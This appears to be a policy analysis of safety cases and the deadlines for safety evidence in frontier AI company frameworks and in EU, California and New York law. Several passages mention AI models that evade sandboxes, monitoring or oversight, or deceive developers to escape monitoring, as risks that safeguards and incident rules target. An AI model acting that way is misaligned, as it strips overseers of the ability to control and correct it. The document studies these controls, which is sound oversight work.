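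*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) points out that Leveson's criticisms echo Haddon-Cave's. He listed "self-fulfilling prophesies" among the faults of military safety cases, because the people who wrote them argued that equipment was safe without examining what might make it unsafe. He was also wary of Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that starts from a claim such as "the system is safe" and branches down to the evidence. Starting from the claim makes it easy to choose evidence to fit. Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable" when used properly, so his review does not support abolishing them.

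Several practitioners on the mailing list rejected the charge of bias. Peter Ladkin, a professor at the University of Bielefeld, asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs were not badly affected by the same bias. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, another message, says that some companies submit the same arguments for the same equipment under both safety-case and civil aviation rules. Its writer had seen no sign of systematic bias in how assessors in safety-case regimes worked. These are informed impressions, but biased reviewers are unlikely to notice their own bias, and civil aviation assessors may be biased too.

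The same author did see a bias in another rule, which lets developers justify reusing a program because it is "proven in use". The rule is part of an international standard for safety-related software, and the author considered its requirements weak. The Nimrod team made much the same "proven in use" argument about an aircraft. So the temptation to treat a good record as proof of safety also exists outside safety-case regimes.

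Other specialists concede more to Leveson. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk, though they dismiss the assumption behind some criticisms that developers write safety cases only at the end of development. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, says researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of the bias.

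Starting the safety case early would make unwelcome evidence easier to accept, because the team could still change the design. It would not remove the bias, because an author can become attached to a conclusion at any stage. To remove it, a project needs someone whose job is to attack the argument. Kelly warned in his list of traps that projects often have people skilled at building a safety case but nobody skilled at challenging it.

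Audits do not necessarily catch a poor safety case. Haddon-Cave found that auditors of military safety cases tended to check the process and neglect the substance. A former railway inspector told an earlier inquiry, into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London, that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

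The evidence is too weak to show whether money and effort spent on safety cases would do more good elsewhere. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins looked for research on this and found little serious work. The main study they identified, by Rinehart and colleagues for NASA in 2017, examined what it would mean for safety cases to "work". Its results came entirely from interviews and published literature, and that literature contained very little systematic empirical research.

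Rinehart and colleagues identified seven claims that supporters make about safety cases, for example that they are more comprehensive than conventional methods and offer an efficient route to certification. Habli and his co-authors consider these claims too broad to test easily. They also describe published accounts of large projects that used safety cases, including one on the Channel Tunnel, as little more than detailed anecdotes. None of this work gives a figure for how many accidents safety cases have prevented.

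Techniques for calculating how much confidence an argument deserves have a similar weakness. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reports that researchers who propose them rarely test them through controlled experiments or historical studies. Instead, they usually offer an example in which the calculation gives a plausible answer.

Accidents are rare, companies keep their safety cases private, and few would pay to develop the same system twice. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins therefore outline a more practical study of aircraft software, which they have not carried out. It would compare three approaches:

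- a safety case with an explicit argument
- a detailed log of hazards showing that every risk is low or tolerable
- the records that the aviation software standard DO-178C requires

Researchers would use surveys, interviews and observation to find out whether engineers understood the hazards better. They would then count safety events caused by the software over five years of operation.

The three authors suggest that the results might depend on how familiar the technology is. A more rigorous argument might achieve very little for conventional braking software but reduce safety events for an unmanned aircraft that taxis by itself. If so, frontier AI would be a good candidate for safety cases, because both the systems and their hazards are new. But the authors also suspect that too much formal notation could hide the uncertainties that are hardest to formalise, and frontier AI has many of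 those.

None of these studies isolates the effect of timing. Measuring it would require comparing similar systems with early and late safety cases, while allowing for the likelihood that well-run organisations start earlier. The Nimrod is a single case, and its late start coincided with budget cuts, outsourcing and poor supervision, so it cannot show how much timing mattered. AI developers could more realistically start by counting the changes to data, training or access that each safety case prompted, and recording when they happened.

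### Are AI safety cases becoming paperwork?

Feakins and colleagues fear that AI developers could repeat the failure that Haddon-Cave called "paper safety". They say a safety case should grow out of continuous risk management, in which a team identifies hazards, reduces the risks and records what remains. Without that work, the safety case is only a way to approve decisions the developer has already made. Feakins and colleagues see this danger in AI research that uses safety cases mainly to justify deployment after development.

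The clearest example Feakins and colleagues give is an influential framework by Clymer and colleagues, which applies to a limited "deployment window" and focuses on deployment decisions. Feakins and colleagues also criticise a template by AISI researchers for basing the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack directly on evidence, without explaining why that evidence is sufficient.

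Feakins and colleagues also think this narrow use has misled others about what a safety case is. Bowen and colleagues, who work on AI safety, wrote that a developer needs only one compelling argument, after which "testing can stop". Feakins and colleagues reply that safety engineers keep evaluating a system until it is retired. They acknowledge that Bowen and colleagues may have misread an old military standard, so the misunderstanding may not come from the AI literature.

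The charge is partly fair. Clymer and colleagues say their framework could also inform decisions about whether to continue training. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the AI researchers they criticise use rigorous evaluations and do not intend to produce rubber stamps. They object that the earlier stages get too little attention. So far, their criticism applies mostly to proposals rather than finished safety cases.

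Feakins and colleagues also argue that AI researchers cannot justify safety cases by pointing to their use in aviation or nuclear power if they leave out the methods those industries use. This is a good objection to borrowing only the name, but the evidence that the original methods prevent accidents is thin, so copying them faithfully would not prove that an AI safety case works. Their alternative is also untested. It diagrams an argument about two hazards, deceptive models and help with weapons of mass destruction, using evidence from existing research.

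The comparison with the Nimrod has limits too. An AI safety case written just before release would be months late, whereas the Nimrod's was decades late. The people who trained the model would probably still be available, and the developer could repeat some of the later training. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that evidence gathered late in development can still stop a product, although that evidence came from internal tests, not a safety case. The problem of a conclusion fixed in advance applies more directly to AI, because a developer with a finished model and a launch date has strong incentives to find the model safe.

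According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that safety cases themselves have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risks throughout development. They see his criticism as an old concern within safety engineering, and as support for their own complaint about AI safety cases.

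That answer deals with the timing but leaves much of Greenblatt's worry unresolved. A team could gather evidence from the first day of a project and still select and interpret it to reach the conclusion it wants. The better reply is that someone still has to judge whether the evidence is good enough to justify training or releasing a model, and if they don't write down their reasoning, nobody else can find the mistakes in it.

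A developer could address Greenblatt's worry by separating testing from arguing for safety. Its testers would report all their findings, favourable or not, before anyone drafted the argument for safety. A second group would then write the strongest argument that the model is dangerous, and the decision-maker would read both arguments. Clymer and colleagues have suggested reviewing "risk cases" alongside safety cases. Feakins and colleagues object that the MOD considered and rejected risk cases, whose inventors meant them to replace safety cases. But the MOD rejected a new name and format for a single document. An opposing document from a separate group would serve a different purpose, and it would be most useful while the developer could still change the model.

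## When AI companies' own frameworks call for evidence

AI companies set many of the first deadlines for their own safety evidence. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before deploying them and, "as appropriate, before and during training".

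The words "as appropriate" leave the earlier assessments to the company's judgement. A company that tested only finished models could still claim to have kept its promise. The signatories also accepted a stricter duty. They would define levels of risk they considered intolerable and, in the extreme, would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below those levels. A company can keep the part about development only if it has some idea of the risk during training, so the commitments imply early testing, although they do not set a date for it.

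### Frameworks and the models that preceded them

Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind followed with the Frontier Safety Framework, Meta with the Frontier AI Framework and xAI with a Risk Management Framework. All five companies had already released frontier models by then.

| Developer | First framework | A frontier model it had already released |
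|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Claude 2, July 2023 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | GPT-4, March 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 |
| Meta | February 2025 | Llama 3.1, July 2024 |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft); August 2025 (final) | Grok 2, August 2024 |

Three of the frameworks predate the Seoul summit, Google DeepMind's by only four days. In a statement for the first summit, held in Britain in November 2023, OpenAI could say only what its framework "will" contain, although it had been selling GPT-4 since March. In its progress report for the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) described the framework as a guide to "safe deployment", which is consistent with the framework appearing after the company had trained its main model.

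xAI published its draft as the Paris summit opened, a week before it released Grok 3. The draft applied only to future models that were not yet in development, so Grok 3 fell outside it. xAI had promised a revised version within three months. It took six, and released Grok 4 in the meantime.

To judge whether a framework came in time for a particular model, a reviewer needs to know when training began, which companies rarely announce. The release date shows only that training had ended by then. For example, Meta released Llama 4 two months after publishing its framework, and must have chosen the model's data and design well before the release. The framework could still govern the release, but it came too late to influence the decision to train the model.

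The delay may have done little harm. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that the company's models had until then been too limited to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, even without safeguards. This is the company's own judgement, and it is not evidence that later models are safe.

### Finding the deadline

To work out when a framework requires evidence, a reader has to find what triggers the requirement, what evidence is needed, which decision it informs and who can refuse approval. Companies seldom put these in one place, so the reader usually has to piece a deadline together from different parts of the framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, treats the timing of evaluations, the conditions for halting development and accountability as separate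 elements.

OpenAI's framework, for example, calls for evidence when a new or updated deployment might plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks no existing report covers. This includes every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and any agent, even one used only inside the company, that substantially advances what AI systems can do. It can also include changes to older models. Before letting customers fine-tune a model already on sale, meaning train it further on their own data, OpenAI would have to revisit the existing evidence because it might no longer apply.

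OpenAI presents the evidence in two reports, which together come fairly close to a safety case. The Capabilities Report gives the results of automated tests. For each test, OpenAI chooses in advance a score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. If the model has reached one, OpenAI also compiles a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could happen, matches each with safeguards, and states how well the safeguards work, how much risk remains and what the report cannot establish.

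Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more tests or propose different safeguards, but it cannot refuse deployment. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it. OpenAI later proposed a stricter process for training runs, in which each senior reviewer would hold a veto, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*.

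OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements, states that risk assessment "may take place" throughout a model's life, including during development, and that models in scope undergo a set of tests before deployment. Only the second statement gives reviewers a deadline to check. For harmful manipulation, such as using a model in influence operations, OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it, so much of the evidence about that risk would arrive when the public is already using the model.

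OpenAI's two documents also define severe harm differently. The Preparedness Framework covers thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The governance framework sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A risk could therefore require evidence under one document but not the other. OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach when it published the governance framework, but a reviewer still has to check both.

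The governance framework requires OpenAI to write down why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. This is especially useful because each of those conditions can trigger a new decision.

### High and Critical at OpenAI

OpenAI uses two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in three areas of risk. A model with High capability makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier. It might help someone with only basic training make a known biological weapon, or automate cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model with Critical capability opens a route to severe harm that has no ready precedent, for example by helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new pathogen, or by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

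OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for High models before deployment and safeguards for Critical models during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them. Much of the danger from a High model comes from the people who use it, but a Critical model might do serious damage from inside the company. The framework mentions OpenAI's own infrastructure as one possible target.

The detailed rules are less tidy, because some duties for High models also begin before release.

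| Area | Due at High | Due at Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Security controls during development; safeguards against misuse before external release | Development stops until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security controls |
| Cybersecurity | The same, plus safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use | The same |
| AI self-improvement | Security controls during development | The same |

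The extra requirement for cybersecurity concerns models that might act against their developer's intentions. A model that is good at hacking could get around the sandboxes and monitoring that OpenAI relies on to control its other risks. OpenAI therefore wants evidence about the model's behaviour, or the controls around it, before many employees use it. This deadline is earlier than the public release, so someone who remembered only "High means before deployment" might schedule the evidence too late.

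A larger problem is that OpenAI might not know during development that a model had become Critical. The framework schedules its standard tests before deployment and doesn't set an amount of training after which a model must be tested. It does provide for testing a checkpoint earlier if forecasts and threat models suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release, and the Safety Advisory Group can ask for deeper tests if early results look worrying.

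Suppose OpenAI starts a training run in January and plans to release the model in October. It forecasts that the model will stay well below the Critical threshold, so nobody selects a checkpoint for testing. In June, reinforcement learning takes the model past the threshold. The safeguards were due then, but OpenAI may not learn that the model crossed the threshold until it runs the release tests in September. Its employees could notice sooner, and the framework commits OpenAI to start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold. But the strictest deadline in the framework would still depend on a forecast, and AI developers are not good at forecasting particular abilities.

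OpenAI could fix this by requiring at least one checkpoint test during each frontier run, on a date chosen before the run begins. If the forecast were wrong, OpenAI would then find out while the safeguards were only slightly late.

### Has the rewritten framework appeared?

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had no models at the Critical level and expected to update its framework again before any model reached that level. In August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports the company's explanation that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first outlined in a document much of which dated from 2023. OpenAI said it was also adding safeguards earlier in development, monitoring more of the process and applying tougher safeguards when scaling up training after pretraining.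 *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

Two weeks later, on 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed a model called Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the first to receive that rating. The post linked to the existing framework's announcement for the definition of the threshold.

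OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewrite by late November 2026. In late September it was still working on a framework to codify its documentation for training runs. The posts listed on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November include an update to the rules for how its models should behave, but no new Preparedness Framework. During that period the company released GPT-6 Cyber and rated it Critical under "its safety framework", according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI's 18 November description of a three-stage process may well preview the rewrite, but OpenAI did not publish it under the framework's name.

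On this evidence, a Critical model arrived before the update that OpenAI had "expected" to publish first, though an expectation is weaker than a promise. The instruction to stop development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards is a firmer test. OpenAI did show restraint in August, when it paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold and suspended many projects involving Astra until they could meet a tougher security standard. *Path to Astra* also has a section on the safeguards that Critical capabilities require, so OpenAI may have specified them there instead of in the framework.

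To settle the matter, a reviewer would need to know when OpenAI first forecast that Astra might be Critical, when it approved the new safeguards, and what training it did on the model between those dates. A revised framework published in 2027 could not supply that information.

### How the five frameworks compare

The table below covers the second version of OpenAI's framework, version 3.0 of Anthropic's, and the 2025 versions of the other three companies' frameworks. Newer versions may have replaced those from 2025. Companies revise these documents often, so anyone scheduling work around one should check for a newer version and keep a dated copy.

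| Framework | Trigger | Evidence due | What the company may not do without it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A deployment that might reach a new threshold; a checkpoint if forecasts justify it | Capabilities Report; Safeguards Report | Deploy a High model; continue developing a Critical one | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Mainly the calendar, and the release of much more capable models | Risk reports; a public roadmap of safety work | No general bar on continuing development | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
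| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Regular tests that show a model nearing a critical capability level | A safety case | Release the model widely; for some risks, use it internally on a large scale | A corporate governance body |
| Meta, February 2025 | Development of a model that could enable a catastrophic scenario | Tests against each scenario; an assessment of remaining risk | Release a high-risk model; continue developing a critical-risk one | Senior leadership |
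| xAI, August 2025 | Deployment | Benchmark results, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests | Deploy a model that misses the criteria | Company management, with a named owner for each risk |

Google DeepMind's framework is the closest of the five to nuclear and offshore industry practice, because someone must judge a safety case adequate before the model goes into wide use. The September 2025 version extended this requirement to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Like the other frameworks, it lets the company choose the reviewer.

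xAI's criteria are the easiest for an outsider to check, since they are numbers. They also show the weakness of a purely numerical test. A model that answers fewer than one in 20 restricted requests has met the criterion, but the result reveals little about what it could do for a patient attacker who kept rephrasing the question.

Meta's and OpenAI's frameworks both call for stopping development when a model reaches their highest level, but both companies may struggle to detect this in time. None of the five companies gives an outside body the power to refuse permission to proceed. Their deadlines work like hold points at nuclear plants, which work cannot pass without approval, only if company leaders are willing to enforce them even when that disrupts launch plans.

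### From multiples of compute to judgement

The early frameworks did schedule tests during training and measured progress in effective compute, the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a developer uses five times as much computation as before, and its new algorithms get twice as much out of each unit, effective compute grows tenfold.

OpenAI's first framework called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. Anthropic chose to test at every fourfold increase, including partway through training, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

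These factors produce quite different testing schedules. For a model trained with 100 times the effective compute of the last model tested, OpenAI's rule would have called for six tests before the run ended, at just over 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 times the starting level. Anthropic's would have called for three, at 4, 16 and 64 times, and Google DeepMind's for two, at 6 and 36 times. With a sixfold interval, a model could gain a dangerous ability just after one test and have it for much of the run before the next test.

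With a schedule of this kind, nobody has to decide in the middle of a run whether the model seems capable enough to need testing. The developer can estimate before the run when each test will be due, book the testers and set the run to pause. A reviewer can later compare the training log with the test dates.

All three companies later loosened or dropped the multiples. In October 2024 Anthropic changed its rule to require a full assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed, or when six months of other improvements had built up. It still defined "notably more capable" as a fourfold increase in effective compute. It explained that a three-month interval would have pushed its teams to prioritise frequent tests over thorough ones and better methods. It also disclosed that it had once finished a set of evaluations three days late. The delay was probably harmless,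 but without a fixed interval an outsider could not have known the evaluations were late.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework replaced the sixfold rule with regular testing, at intervals the company can shorten if models improve faster than expected. Two months later, OpenAI dropped its own multiple and tied the standard tests to deployment. OpenAI explained in its framework that advances in reasoning can give models new capabilities with less training than before, so it was releasing better models more often and needed automated tests that could keep up.

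OpenAI is right that the old measure has a flaw. Effective compute worked best when most progress came from larger pretraining runs, but a relatively short period of reinforcement learning can now change what a model does while adding little to the compute total. This is a reason to add triggers for the later stages of training, but not to drop the ones for pretraining, where compute still measures progress fairly well.

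The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) describes a November 2026 essay in which OpenAI proposed shared capability thresholds based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. Perplexity can be measured on any checkpoint, so such thresholds could bring back fixed tests during training.

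The proposal has some of the same weaknesses as effective compute. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures because they come from its internal code. The essay leaves open who would enforce the limits.

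A developer can schedule tests without a perfect measure. It could test a model after every fourfold increase in pretraining compute, at fixed points in reinforcement learning, or before connecting the model to any new kind of tool, whichever came first. This would take more testing time, and some tests would probably find nothing.

### Anthropic's changing promises

Anthropic's policy has the longest history of the five and shows most clearly how a deadline can weaken. The first version, from September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the safety levels laboratories use for dangerous microbes. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of autonomy, and it required stronger security and stricter conditions for deployment. If its models became too capable for its existing safeguards,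 Anthropic would pause training until the safeguards were adequate.

Anthropic had not yet written the rules for ASL-4, but it promised to define that level before training ASL-3 models. In practice, this meant before continuing a training run that had triggered the ASL-3 tests. Defining ASL-4 first would have kept Anthropic from setting the threshold to fit a finished model's score.

Later revisions dropped the promise. By May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, it had described some of the capabilities that would require ASL-4 but had not fully set out the safeguards. The journalist Garrison Lovely accused the company of quietly backing away from its commitment. In Anthropic's defence, it had applied ASL-3 as a precaution, without having established that the model needed it, and had concluded that the model did not need ASL-4. Still, the original promise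 would have required Anthropic to write the complete rules first.

Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard that month, about a week before the release. The revised standard no longer required the company to protect the model's weights against certain employees who already had access to the systems that handle them. The change may have been reasonable, since insiders with that kind of access are very hard to stop. But a reviewer should still scrutinize any revision made shortly before a requirement must be met, and ask whether the company would have met the old version.

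Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the central pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company also separated the steps it would take on its own from those it recommended to the whole industry, and introduced a published roadmap of safety goals and periodic risk reports.

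Anthropic gave several reasons. Its thresholds were blurrier than it had expected, because tests could often no longer rule out a dangerous ability but could not show that a model had it either. Some of the safeguards planned for higher levels, particularly security against the most capable governments, looked impossible for a company to achieve alone. Governments had not introduced the rules that Anthropic had hoped its example would encourage. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would not have helped anyone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

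Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, told the same magazine that the change suggested methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. He welcomed the emphasis on public reporting but worried that, without clear thresholds, the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. Other critics objected that the pledge had mattered because it would bind the company even when competition made it hard to keep.

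Anthropic's argument about competitors is serious, and OpenAI makes a narrower version of it in its framework. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection, but only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions give a reviewer something to check. Whether Anthropic has a significant lead is much harder to check from outside, because nobody outside a rival company knows how good its unreleased models are.

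The competitive argument also doesn't justify producing the evidence later. Anthropic could decide to continue a risky run because its rivals were continuing theirs, and still write its justification before continuing. That justification would have to state what the company knew and why it accepted the danger. Blurred thresholds are a better reason for changing the policy, because people can dispute whether a threshold has been reached when a pause depends on an unclear test result. But they also strengthen the case for agreeing in advance how to treat unclear results.

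Anthropic can still choose to slow down. Later in 2026, according to InfoCom, it delayed pretraining new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident. This may have been more cautious than the old policy would have required at the time. But because Anthropic published no trigger for the delay, outsiders cannot tell what evidence led to it or what the company needed to see before starting again.

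## When the law calls for evidence

A company can change its own deadlines for producing safety evidence, but not those set by law. The European Union and California already impose legal deadlines on frontier developers. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Most of the evidence about a particular model is due when the developer releases the model, or later. During training, the developer mainly has to give the authorities a notice, a general policy and reports of certain incidents. No rule in force in the EU or California requires a developer to get official approval before training a model.

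### General-purpose models in the EU

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the products built on them. Its strictest duties for such models apply to those with "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of when the model meets the condition or it becomes known that the model will.

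The second half of that rule can move the deadline to before training. Companies reserve computing power well in advance, so they usually know how large a run will be. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, providers should estimate the total training compute before the main pretraining run and notify the Commission if the estimate passes the threshold. This gives the Commission advance warning of a large model, but in the notice providers only have to show that the model meets the condition, not argue that it will be safe.

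The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more detailed than the Act. A company that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, and other companies have to show this some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

A signatory to the code must confirm its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and give the Commission's AI Office access to it within five business days of confirming it. The framework must name points during the model's life when the company will run lighter tests. The company can define these points by elapsed time, training compute, stage of development or new access to tools, among other measures. The code therefore keeps tests scheduled during training, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind loosened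 or dropped in their own frameworks. But the company chooses the points and could choose very few.

Signatories also promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. No outsider has to agree with that judgement at the time.

The model report is due by the time the company places the model on the EU market. It must explain in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and identify foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. OpenAI's governance framework contains a matching rule. This report is the closest thing to a safety case in any of the laws discussed here, but the company does not need the AI Office to accept it before releasing the model. A company acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version immediately.

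The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, conduct its own model evaluations, and require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that amendments in July expanded the AI Office's enforcement role.

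It is less clear how firmly any of this applies during training. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. One of the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, also excludes certain models that a company uses purely for internal processes. A developer that intends to sell its model in Europe has good reason to follow the code from the start, but one that trains a model for its own research and never offers it to Europeans could argue that it has very few obligations to the Commission.

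Providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 also get extra time to comply, until 2 August 2027. Some will retire those models before then without producing the evidence.

### High-risk systems after the postponement

The Act has another set of rules for "high-risk" systems, a category based on a system's purpose, not on how much computing went into it. Stand-alone high-risk systems include software for recruitment, education, biometrics and access to essential services. Others are built into products that EU safety rules already cover.

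Article 9 requires providers to test such a system before it goes on the market and, "as appropriate", at any time during development. As in the Seoul commitments, the words "as appropriate" leave the earlier tests largely to the company's judgement. The article is stricter about the criteria for passing, because providers must test against measures and thresholds they defined beforehand.

The technical documentation is also due before the system goes on the market, but a provider can't properly produce it in the last month of a project. The documentation has to describe the main design choices, give the reasons for them, and include test reports that the responsible people dated and signed. The provider must also examine its training data for bias.

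The provider then carries out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the requirements. Most providers of stand-alone systems do this assessment themselves. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, called a notified body, which can refuse a certificate. Systems built into regulated products go through the product's own assessment procedure, which often involves a notified body too. If the provider later makes a substantial change, it has to repeat the assessment.

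These duties would have applied to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026, but amendments called the AI Omnibus came into force six days earlier and delayed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and to systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months.

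Systems already on sale when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. Cuatrecasas notes that the Omnibus clarified this exemption. Under the Commission's proposal, one unit lawfully on the market would exempt later units of the same unchanged type. A company with a product nearly ready in autumn 2027 will therefore have a reason to release it before December and then leave the design unchanged, even if a redesign would make it safer. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists a separate date in August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities.

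### Standards that arrive after the design

The requirements for high-risk systems are broad. Article 15, for instance, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Engineers need technical standards to learn what that means for a particular product. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. Committees then draft each standard, invite public comments and vote. If the Commission cites the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement.

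Suppose a company designs a recruitment tool in early 2026, while the standard on bias is still a draft. It collects applicants' records, trains the model and deletes the personal details it no longer needs. In 2027 the final standard requires separate error rates for several groups of applicants, including one that the company never recorded. The tool may be fair, but the company cannot show this in the required way without collecting new data. It could lawfully argue that it meets the Act's requirements without using the standard, but this is harder. For some biometric systems, a company that has not fully applied the standards also cannot check its own work and must go to a notified body.

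The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025. In October 2025 the first of them, on quality management, had only just gone out for public comment, and CEN and CENELEC were aiming to have the set available by the end of 2026. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, says the Omnibus is meant to ensure that standards, guidelines and national authorities are in place before enforcement begins, so the set was evidently still incomplete in July 2026. A published standard gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, so a company should check there before relying on one.

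The Commission was also late with its guidance on which systems count as high-risk. The Act set a deadline of 2 February 2026, but the guidance was still a draft when the Omnibus appeared in July, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*. Some companies were therefore designing systems without being sure whether the rules would cover them.

The same thing happened with general-purpose models. The code of practice was due by 2 May 2025 and appeared on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties it explains took effect. Companies had already trained, or nearly finished training, the models they released that August.

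Postponing enforcement gives companies time to read the standards before they face penalties, but it does not help a team that has to choose its data now. That team can work from the latest draft, record which draft it used and keep more data than the draft calls for, where privacy law allows. Once the final standard is cited, the team can compare the system with it. If the system needs changes, finding out before December 2027 is much cheaper than finding out later.

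### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. A company becomes a "frontier developer" once it starts training such a model, even if it has used only part of the planned computing power. Most of the duties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

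A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer assesses catastrophic risk, protects unreleased model weights, and reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively internally. It must also cover the risk that a model used internally will get around the developer's oversight. The law applies to a developer once it begins training, so the framework must be in place before the model exists. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

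The law requires a developer to produce a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model. A large developer must include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part. The law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a company's own use does not trigger the requirement.

A large developer must separately send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets, so it may arrive well after employees start using a model.

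One of California's incident rules can apply during training. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, even if it has not released the model involved. These incidents include cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The report covers a failure that has already happened, but the state may receive it months before release.

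New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that brought the law much closer to California's, so it requires developers to publish frameworks but not to get prior approval. New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and it is creating an office within its financial regulator to oversee large developers.

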